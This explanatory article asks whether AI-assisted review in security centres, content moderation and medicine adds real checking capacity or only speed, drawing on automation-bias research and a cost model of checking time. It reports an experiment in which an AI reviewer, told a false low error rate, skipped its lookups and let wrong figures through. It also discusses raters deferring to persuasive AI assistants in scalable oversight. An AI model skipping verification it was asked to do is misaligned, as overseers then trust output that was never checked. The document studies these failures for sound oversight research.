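# Does AI-assisted review give human overseers more capacity, or only more speed?

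## What is AI-assisted review, and what is a human reviewer supposed to add?

In AI-assisted review, a person checks items that an AI system has already sorted, judged or described. The items may be warnings from security software, posts on a social network, changes to a computer program or answers from an AI model. The person usually keeps the final say, at least formally. Organisations want this help because they have more items than their staff can read. The most visible gain is speed, as each person finishes more items per hour. Whether that person also finds more problems, including the AI's own mistakes, depends a good deal on which parts of the checking the AI has taken over.

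### One alert and one post

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's networks and decides which alerts point to real attacks. The alerts come from software that matches activity against detection rules. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes three tiers of analyst. The first sorts incoming alerts, the second investigates incidents, and the third hunts for intruders that no rule has detected.

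Suppose an alert suggests that someone has guessed an employee's password. A first-tier analyst working without AI first checks quickly whether the alert matters. According to *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), the analyst then usually looks for related signals, gathers context, weighs the evidence of a break-in and decides whether to pass the case up. *LEGION* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate alerts, breaks the investigation of a suspected account takeover into thirteen steps modelled on a SOC playbook. An analyst following such a playbook looks up the user and the account's security groups, which show how much an intruder could reach. The analyst then pulls the sign-in records for two days either side of the alert and checks the location and reputation of each internet address in them, and whether it belongs to a VPN (a service that hides where a connection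 comes from) or appears in a feed of known threats.

If the employee is at a conference abroad, the analyst closes the alert. Otherwise, the analyst escalates it to a more senior colleague. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so a wrong closure lets the attack continue undetected, while a needless escalation takes a colleague's time.

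With AI, the analyst may receive the same alert with part of the work already done, or may not receive it at all. Microsoft offers a Security Alert Triage Agent, an AI program that works through alerts without step-by-step instructions. It starts automatically when a supported alert appears, examines the evidence, labels the alert malicious or a false alarm, and records the reasons for the label. It closes alerts it labels false alarms and leaves those it labels malicious open for an analyst. The analyst sees a card with the verdict and the main evidence, can open a record of the agent's steps, and can change the classification.

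Content moderation is the corresponding work on online platforms, and it involves deciding whether a post breaks the rules and what should happen to it. On Reddit, users report some posts and a rule-based program flags others by matching patterns, according to *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025). All of these posts go into a queue, where a moderator decides whether each one stays up. Large companies also pay contractors for this work. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of Meta's contractors.

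A moderator without AI reads the reported post, looks at the conversation around it, finds the rule that might apply, and then leaves the post up, takes it down or makes it less visible. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports on doctoral student Tania Chatterjee's interviews with moderators in India, who routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each.

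At Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, software removes posts that plainly break the rules and passes the unclear ones to human moderators. According to Meta, the software ranks posts for review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to be violations. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* says the software also sends each post to a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, who marks which policy the post broke. Meta has added slur highlighting and pop-up definitions to the review tool. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do more. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes tools that interpret a community's guidelines and point the moderator to the clauses that matter for the case.

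The human share of this work is shrinking. Meta (2026) plans to give more enforcement to advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on contractors, while people keep the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that AI would take over more than 90% of review for some formats by the end of the year. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the change is contentious inside the company.

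### Four forms of assistance

Behind these products are four kinds of help, and each replaces a different human step.

An AI system can take over triage by reordering or shortening the queue. Triage means sorting items by urgency or likely harm, so that people examine some first and others late or never. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish filtering, which suppresses alerts before any analyst sees them, from prioritisation, which ranks the alerts that remain. When a team has more alerts than it can read, the two can have the same effect. Analysts never reach the lowest-ranked alerts, so however carefully they read the ones at the top, they miss an attack ranked near the bottom just as they would if it had been filtered out.

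The system can also show a verdict, such as "false alarm" or "probably hate speech", which replaces the reviewer's first judgement. A moderator who sees the verdict has to decide whether to disagree with it. That is a different task from working out what a post is, even though the buttons on the screen may be the same.

When software shows evidence, it does the searching and leaves the judgement to the person. It might fetch the sign-in records, group alerts that seem to belong to one attack, or explain an obscure command. Singh and colleagues found something close to this when they studied how 45 analysts at the security company eSentire used GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI. The analysts mostly asked it to interpret technical data and polish their writing, and made the decisions themselves. Showing evidence is the mildest form of help, but it can still affect the outcome. If the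 software never fetches a sign-in from a second country, the analyst may judge the incomplete file correctly and still get the case wrong.

Finally, the AI can draft the conclusion and leave the person to sign it. Security teams used to collect and write up the history of an incident by hand, but Microsoft now has its Copilot assistant produce the report, including the steps that analysts took and the comments they left. Much of this work is clerical, but a person who has to set out a case in writing has a chance to notice that a piece is missing, and someone who only reads a fluent draft may miss the gap.

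Real systems combine these forms. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a set of AI agents that query a company's security tools, reach a verdict and issue a report with suggested follow-ups. As a precaution, the whole alert counts as needing action if any one line of investigation calls for escalation. Microsoft's triage agent shortens the queue, gives a verdict and shows evidence, but its false alarms are easier to catch than the threats it misses. An alert that it wrongly calls malicious stays open, so an analyst will probably find the mistake, while one that it wrongly calls harmless is closed, and the analyst has to look it up to read the reasoning.

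### Measures and terms

An imagined shift can illustrate most of the vocabulary. An AI system labels 1,000 posts, 50 of which break the rules, and gets 40 of the labels wrong. A moderator then reviews all the posts and corrects 10 of the wrong labels. The moderator removes 40 of the 50 posts that break the rules, along with 20 harmless posts by mistake.

| Term | Meaning | In this shift |
|---|---|---|
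| Throughput | The number of items a reviewer or team disposes of in a given time, whatever the quality of the check | 1,000 posts |
| Base rate (prevalence) | The share of all items in the queue that really are errors or threats | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Catch rate (recall, sensitivity) | The share of real errors or threats among the reviewed items that the review finds | 40 of 50, or 80% |
| False alarm (false positive) | A flag on an item that has nothing wrong with it | Each of the 20 harmless posts |
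| Escape rate | The share of finished items that still contain an error after review | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Review capacity | The number of errors or threats a process catches in a given time, read together with the share it misses | 40 caught, 20% missed |
| Catch rate on AI errors | The share of the assisting AI's own mistakes that the human reviewer corrects | 10 of 40, or 25% |

A moderator who approved all 1,000 posts unread would have the same throughput and a catch rate of zero.

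Base rates differ enormously between queues, which affects how to read the other numbers. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* cites Microsoft's figure that 90% of the emails people report as phishing are harmless, so the base rate in that queue is about 10%. Clearing one harmless email can take an analyst up to half an hour. Threats are far rarer in the full alert stream of a SOC. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operation in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. An analyst there who closed every alert without reading it would be right about 99.99% of the time but miss every attack.

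Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking and to discount evidence against it. For example, the moderators in Chatterjee's study were more likely to lean on tools that removed flagged words because, as the University of Queensland explains, this was quicker than making their own assessment. The bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an analyst overlooks an intruder who set off no alert. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice, as when an analyst locks a colleague's account because the software wrongly labeled it hijacked.

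Over-reliance has a narrower meaning, which is following the AI when it is wrong and the person alone would have done better. For example, a moderator over-relies if they speak the dialect of a post and would have recognised it as a joke, but remove it because the AI labelled it a "threat". If the moderator would have misread the joke anyway, the AI was still wrong, but its label did no extra harm.

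Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. For example, an analyst who has seen forty harmless login warnings might close the next one without opening the sign-in records. Ndichu and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between detection rules that err on the side of warning and the limited time analysts have to respond. Analysts cope by skimming for high severity scores or writing blanket rules that silence whole classes of alert, and either habit can cause them to miss an attack.

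A manager can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by placing known ones, called seeded errors, in the queue. One example is a fake phishing email placed among the real reports.

### The two jobs of a reviewer

A person who reviews with AI may be there to help find more problems, such as intruders, scams, and bugs, or to catch the AI's own mistakes. Job descriptions seldom separate these two purposes, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on the other.

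Suppose a batch of emails contains 100 phishing attempts. An analyst working alone finds 80, and an AI system working alone finds 90. If the analyst works with the AI and approves every verdict it gives, the pair finds the same 90 as the AI alone. The organisation catches more phishing than it did with the analyst alone, and the analyst gets through the batch much faster. But the analyst has found none of the ten attempts the AI missed, so the arrangement provides no check on the AI.

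In the second job, a person can add something that the AI did not have or did not use, such as a phone call to the employee whose account looks hijacked, knowledge of local slang, or long experience of one company's odd but innocent habits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, makes the general point that people and AI assistants do best together when their strengths differ. A reviewer who has only the AI's evidence and twenty seconds to read it has little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

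Meta also uses its reviewers' decisions to train its moderation technology, so if a reviewer simply repeats a wrong label, the system can be trained on the mistake as a confirmed example. Companies that automate most of the first job tend to describe the remaining human role in terms of the second. In Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, for instance, experts test the models, validate their performance and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

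The second job matters most in scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI outputs they could not judge well unaided. (Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight.) Developers commonly train AI models by having people compare answers and pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI-written contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second AI, trained to find flaws, could point to a few lines, and a lawyer could quickly judge whether they are a problem. In a related method called debate, two copies of a model try to expose the flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. The aim is a verdict as good as the one the person would give if they understood all the AI's reasons and could reflect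 on them without limit.

In a security operations center (SOC), a reviewer who misses the AI's errors may still help stop more attacks, but for someone who rates AI answers, finding those errors is the whole job. The rater's assistant is also an AI, possibly a copy of the model being rated, and it can be wrong or misleading too. Shah and colleagues warn that raters who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person. If the rating is then used in training, the model learns from the mistake that the rater approved.

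## How can a gain in capacity be told from a gain in speed?

Suppose a security team's queue holds 1,000 alerts, 20 of which are real threats. A reviewer working alone has time to read 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.4 minutes. Those 200 contain four threats on average, and a reviewer who catches 80% of them finds 3.2.

The team then installs an AI system that finds 16 of the 20 threats. The reviewer now signs off on all 1,000 alerts in one shift, at about 29 seconds each. At that pace, the reviewer accepts the 16 threats the AI found and notices 10% of the four it missed, an average of 0.4 more.

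| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Items signed off | 200 | 1,000 |
| Threats caught | 3.2 | 16.4 |
| The person's own finds | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Threats signed off as harmless | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Escape rate among finished items | 0.40% | 0.36% |
| Threats in items that nobody read | 16 | 0 |

Throughput, the number of items signed off, is useful for planning how many people are needed to clear the queue but not for judging quality.

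The number of threats caught measures review capacity, which has risen about fivefold, from 3.2 to 16.4. But the AI alone would have caught 16, so the person adds only 0.4. The share of the AI's errors that the person catches, 10% here, shows whether the person is a working check on the AI. The total hardly depends on this rate: it would be 16 if the reviewer caught none of the AI's misses, and 19.2 if the reviewer caught them at the old rate of 80%. A manager who sees the fivefold rise has no obvious reason to ask why the total isn't 19.2.

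The reviewer could instead accept the AI's 16 finds without checking them and spend the shift reading cleared alerts at the old pace. If the AI raised no false alarms, it would clear 984 alerts. By reading 200 of these, the reviewer would catch an average of about 0.65 missed threats, more than by skimming everything.

Whether the new arrangement is safer also depends on what happens to unread items. An attack continues while the alert about it goes unread, so this team is far better off with the AI. But a code change that needs approval does no harm while it waits. A team of code reviewers with the same numbers would approve 3.6 bad changes per shift with the AI, up from 0.8 without it.

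Even at a low error rate, errors add up as volume grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a measurement in which AI-written clinical summaries contained invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At that rate, a reader may rarely see an invented statement. But if a clinic went from 200 summaries a week to 1,000 and caught no invented statements, the number of summaries containing them would rise from about 3 a week to about 15.

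### Setting errors against minutes

A gain in speed can come from the tool or from less checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) describes two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page financial brief, which takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six. The second analyst saves 28 more minutes but leaves the two wrong figures for someone else to deal with.

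Lijo therefore compares two whole workflows, A with the tool and B without it, on two measures. T is the working time until the worker hands over the result, and D equals 1 if the result contains a defect that an independent audit would find.

Time saved: τ = 1 − E[T_A] / E[T_B]

Excess escaped defects: δ = Pr(D_A = 1) − Pr(D_B = 1)

E stands for the average and Pr for the probability. The auditor has to examine finished work from both workflows without knowing which is which. If δ is negative, the tool has improved quality as well as changed the time. A tool that saves time is better overall if δ is zero or negative, and one that adds time is worse overall if δ is zero or positive.

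When a tool is faster but lets more errors through, its value depends on what an error costs. Lijo does not choose a price, and instead calculates the one at which the decision flips, called the break-even defect cost:

λ = τ × E[T_B] / δ

Suppose a tool shortens each task by 18 minutes, but three more results in every hundred contain a defect. The tool saves time overall only if each extra defect takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix.

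Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took an average of 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took an average of 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The two groups break even if each wrong answer wastes about 47 minutes, roughly nine minutes more than the task took without AI.

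Even time savings need to be measured carefully. In early 2025, the research group METR timed experienced software developers on 246 tasks, with and without the AI tools then available. Lijo calculates from the same data that the tools slowed developers by 19% on the typical task and by 24% in total hours. The developers' own estimates of their speedup were off by about 40 percentage points.

In the alert queue, the time per item falls from 2.4 minutes to 0.48, so τ is 80%. The escape rate falls from 0.40% to 0.36%, so δ is slightly negative. These measures correctly show that the AI clearly improves the workflow as a whole, but neither shows that the reviewer now misses nine in ten of the AI's errors.

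### How long is it worth checking?

Lijo also offers a mathematical model of how long a sensible reviewer would check an AI's work. A draft contains an error with probability q, and the reviewer checks it for V minutes. The model treats checking as a search, with a formula from the US Navy's search theory of the 1940s. If an error is there, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

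where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is present. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15. Each extra five minutes finds 63% of whatever is left, so checking brings diminishing returns.

An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that slips through costs a larger amount, c, later on. The reviewer chooses V to keep the expected total as low as possible:

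V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, the expected saving from one more is q(c − R)/κ × exp(−V/κ), which shrinks as V grows. Setting it equal to 1 gives the best checking time:

V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and q† is a threshold error rate. If the AI's error rate is at or below q†, even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, so the best checking time is zero.

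The escape rate is the error rate times the chance of missing the error, q × exp(−V/κ). With the best V, exp(−V/κ) equals q†/q, so the escape rate is q† whatever the AI's error rate was. This is because the reviewer stops once the remaining chance of an error is too small to justify another minute. A worse draft takes longer to reach that same point.

Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results:

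| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of AI errors caught | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 minutes | 0% | 0.50% |

When the AI improves, a reviewer who knows its true error rate works faster, but the finished work is no more accurate. Accuracy rises only once the AI is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. An organisation that wants to stop checking for this reason would first need many clean audits to know that the error rate is that low.

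In the model, the catch rate on AI errors falls from 96% to 15% as the AI's error rate drops from 20% to 1%, even though the reviewer behaves sensibly throughout. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the AI's error rate and how serious a missed error would be.

An organisation can lower the escape rate while checking is still worthwhile only by changing something other than the AI's accuracy. If better sources or tests halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the escape rate would also halve, to about 0.42%. Easier repairs and higher stakes would also lower it, because both justify longer searches.

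Review time also limits how much a team can gain from a faster AI. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, an expert takes on average 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft. If an expert reviews every draft, the work can go at most 3.6 times as fast, even if no draft needs fixing. In its announcement, OpenAI gave a figure of roughly 100 times, which counts only the model's time.

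### What over-trust costs

A reviewer who overrates the AI checks too little. Suppose the AI's error rate is 20%, but the reviewer believes it is 2%. The reviewer then checks for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8 and catches 58% of the errors instead of 96%. The escape rate rises from 0.85% to about 8.5%.

The reviewer saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, and another 0.8 minutes of repairs because they find fewer errors, for a total of about 12 minutes. But they also miss 7.6 more errors per hundred drafts. At 600 minutes each, these errors add an average of 45.8 minutes per draft, so the organisation loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft, on average.

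If a reviewer underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m but still checks a little, the loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m). The formula also covers a reviewer who overestimates the error rate, with m below 1, but overestimating by a given factor causes a much smaller loss than underestimating by the same factor. In the same example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times its true value wastes about 7 minutes per draft, roughly a fifth of the loss from underestimating it tenfold.

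The people who cause the loss also have trouble seeing it. The 12 minutes appear in the reviewer's own figures the same day, while the 45.8 minutes may fall on a customer or another department months later.

### Where the assumptions give way

These formulas rest on five assumptions. A draft has at most one error that matters, the chance of finding it follows the exponential curve, and a repaired draft is sound. The reviewer picks the checking time that minimises total expected minutes, including the minutes lost to missed errors. The reviewer also commits to that time in advance and reads the whole draft, even after finding an error.

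Lijo tested other detection curves, in which errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on. With these curves, checking time no longer follows the logarithmic rule, and the escape rate is no longer constant. Over-trust made the work both faster and less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons, and never made it slower or more accurate. Lijo also proves that, for any detection curve, over-trust never lengthens the work or reduces escapes.

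If the reviewer stops at the first error, the escape rate is only roughly constant. It rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when the AI errs 30% of the time to 0.84% when it errs 2% of the time. The model also leaves out false alarms, repairs that introduce new errors, and drafts with several errors.

For paid reviewers, the most doubtful assumption is that they consider the full loss from an escaped error. Someone who treats that loss as 60 minutes instead of 600 has a q† of 10%, and would not check an AI that is wrong one time in ten. The moderators in Chatterjee's study commonly chose whichever decision would take the least time, according to the University of Queensland. The model predicts roughly this behavior for people who are judged on speed and get little feedback on their mistakes.

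*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) builds this conflict into a similar model. A worker decides whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result, weighing personal benefits and drawbacks that differ from the employer's. The worker's best choice is to delegate either everything or nothing, so a tiny difference in the ability to spot errors can switch that choice from doing the work by hand to delegating it. Workers who verify well become more valuable to the employer when they get AI. Others delegate too much and become less valuable, even without any bias or miscalculation.

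A crowded queue adds to the pressure to skip checks. Lijo's model counts a minute of checking as one minute, but when other items are waiting, that minute also delays them. If it counts double, q† doubles to about 1.7%. In *Queue & AI*'s (2026) model, when risky drafts become more common, the queue backs up and reviewers' time becomes scarcer. They then let more drafts of middling risk through unread, even though this is when checking would catch the most errors.

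There is good evidence, from work without AI, that people under time pressure search less and approve more. US patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and must approve it unless they can give a reason to refuse. Each promotion cuts the allotted time by 10% to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners through their promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. As their time fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points.

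These hurried senior examiners approved more applications, but inventors with patents from them were less likely to win patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman conclude that at least some of the extra patents were probably invalid, rather than all being good applications that the examiners would previously have refused. AI-assisted review closely resembles this situation when approving takes one click and disagreeing requires a written reason.

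### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model in 540 sessions with AI agents, mainly to see how much an AI reviewer checks and what happens when it is wrong about the error rate. The task used the financial brief from the two-analyst example, with nine figures covering three companies. The source documents were company filings published after the models' training data were collected, so the reviewer could not already know the answers. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or one with two digits swapped.

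The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from Anthropic. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through counted as 600. Checking everything therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if the drafts' error rate was above 4.5%.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But in 96% of reviews it looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them, rather than increasing its effort gradually. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in about three in four reviews, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in every review.

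Lijo then gave the reviewer the same 40 drafts twice, once stating the true error rate of 30% and once claiming it was 3%. The reviewer caught every wrong figure when told the true rate. When told 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average, checked nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and left wrong figures in nine of the finished briefs (22.5%). Since 12 of the drafts contained an error, the catch rate fell from 100% to 25%. Based on the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft and caused 135 minutes of lost time later.

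The reviewer corrected a wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, so it had not become worse at recognising errors. All the errors it missed were in figures it never looked up. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did not solve the problem. In 26 of those reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing, and errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs.

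The experiment tests one AI model and no people. The model's instructions stated the costs, so it was partly doing the arithmetic it had been given. A person isn't given such costs, and may grow tired or be swayed by a well-written draft. The test also could not show whether the escape rate stays constant as drafts improve, because nine lookups always found the error. It does show that a false belief about reliability is enough to make a reviewer faster and worse, even one that corrects every error it looks at.

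### Why speed and agreement hide the catch rate

Organisations often judge reviewers by how quickly they finish. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for trust and safety workers, defines review time, also called handling time, as the time it takes to review an item and decide on it. The guide recommends using it to assess reviewers' performance and to forecast how many moderators a platform will need. Review time is a sensible basis for a forecast, but it is a flawed measure of performance because a reviewer who skips the check scores better than one who does it.

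According to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that counting the alerts a security team processes, or timing how fast analysts close them, encourages analysts to dismiss alerts as false alarms. Managers may still track these numbers privately to see how the service is running, but Chismon advises against reporting them to others, arguably including the analysts.

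A long review is not necessarily a good one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, so the time spent gave some indication of whether they had caught the defect. But part of the difference may be time spent repairing the defect after finding it.

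How active participants were was a poor guide to how well they reviewed the work. They made at least one check beyond the compulsory automated one in 65 of the 71 cases, but only 35 cases included a targeted check that could have exposed the defect. Other checks included rerunning the example that came with the task and asking the agent to check its own code. Confidence was also a poor guide, since participants rated theirs 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong.

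How often a reviewer agrees with the AI is just as ambiguous. Suppose an AI labels 1,000 posts and gets 40 wrong. One reviewer overturns exactly those 40 labels, and another overturns 40 correct labels and leaves every mistake in place. Both agree with the AI 96% of the time, although one has caught all its errors and the other none. In general,

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − f) + e(1 − r)

where e is the AI's error rate, r is the catch rate on AI errors and f is the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Even a manager who knows e cannot work out r from the agreement rate without also knowing f. And when e is small, r hardly affects the result. If the AI gets only four labels wrong in 1,000, a reviewer who catches all of them and one who approves everything differ by 0.4 percentage points.

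*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether people followed the AI when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, but accuracy alone doesn't show this either, because a person who copies a 96% accurate AI will also be 96% accurate.

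Measuring how often reviewers catch AI errors requires knowing which outputs were wrong and looking at those separately. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that do this by measuring reliance on good and bad outputs separately. Detecting over-reliance in the strict sense also requires knowing what the person would have decided alone, so most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's. The researchers can then count the cases in which someone was right, saw wrong advice and kept their original answer. For a working team, however, asking for a first answer on every item uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

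An easier way to spot a problem is to compare how often reviewers overrule the AI with how often it is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrules a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing at all. The comparison can reveal reviewers who approve the AI's output without checking it, but it would not distinguish the two reviewers who each overturned 40 labels.

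Chismon prefers to measure security teams by how long they take to detect and respond to an attack. Real intrusions should be too rare to give a reliable figure, so Chismon recommends simulated attacks, according to Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead*. The testers know exactly what they did and when, so they can check how much of it the analysts found.

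## Why do people check less once a machine has given its verdict?

In Lijo's model, a reviewer weighs what each further minute of checking is worth. In experiments, people also skip checks that would take only a glance, and some later remember seeing evidence that was never there. Psychologists who study pilots have called this automation bias since the 1990s. Researchers still disagree about whether it is a bias or a reasonable way to save effort, and the answer affects which remedies are likely to work.

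### How a verdict becomes a habit

An analyst who gets the guessed-password alert without a verdict has to find facts that distinguish between two explanations, an intruder and an employee on a trip. If the screen already shows "false alarm: employee travelling", the analyst tends to start from that explanation. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) connects such behaviour with anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. It also mentions confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, which affects people who judge AI models' answers too. The analyst looks for a travel booking, finds one and stops without opening the sign-in records, which might have settled the question. The booking doesn't rule out an intruder, who could have stolen the traveller's password.

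The verdict also makes effort seem less necessary. People ease off when they share a job with others, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, thinks they do the same when they share it with a computer, partly because they feel less responsible for the result (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics*, 2000).

Repetition also discourages checking, because an analyst who has spent hours checking a hundred verdicts without finding an error has less motivation to check the next one.

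According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, even clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement.

Omission errors and commission errors need different kinds of vigilance. A wrong instruction gives the person something to check, but when the machine misses a problem, nothing on the screen prompts a check, so the person must already be looking for problems. Security analysts face this difficulty when an AI wrongly clears a malicious email.

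### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed these failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. So they could do the monitoring, but paid less attention to it when they had other work and the automation behaved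 predictably.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then asked whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

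| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 is what remains of the total after the other two rows.)

The aid improved the overall result by five events in a hundred. But the students who had it missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for those without it. They also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six. The aid was wrong on 12% of events, and the gain on the other 88% outweighed the harm. If students had kept reacting the same way, the aid would have done more harm than good once it was wrong on about 20% of events.

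Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway and then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Doctors with a second opinion from software

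The same problem occurs in medicine with clinical decision support, software that suggests diagnoses or warns about prescriptions. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) systematically reviewed the research. Most studies found that the software improved performance overall, but they often missed the new errors it could introduce. A manager who looked only at the bottom row of the table above would likewise see nothing wrong.

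Some of these errors have reached patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another study in which, in 6% of cases, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision to follow a diagnostic system's wrong advice.

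*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

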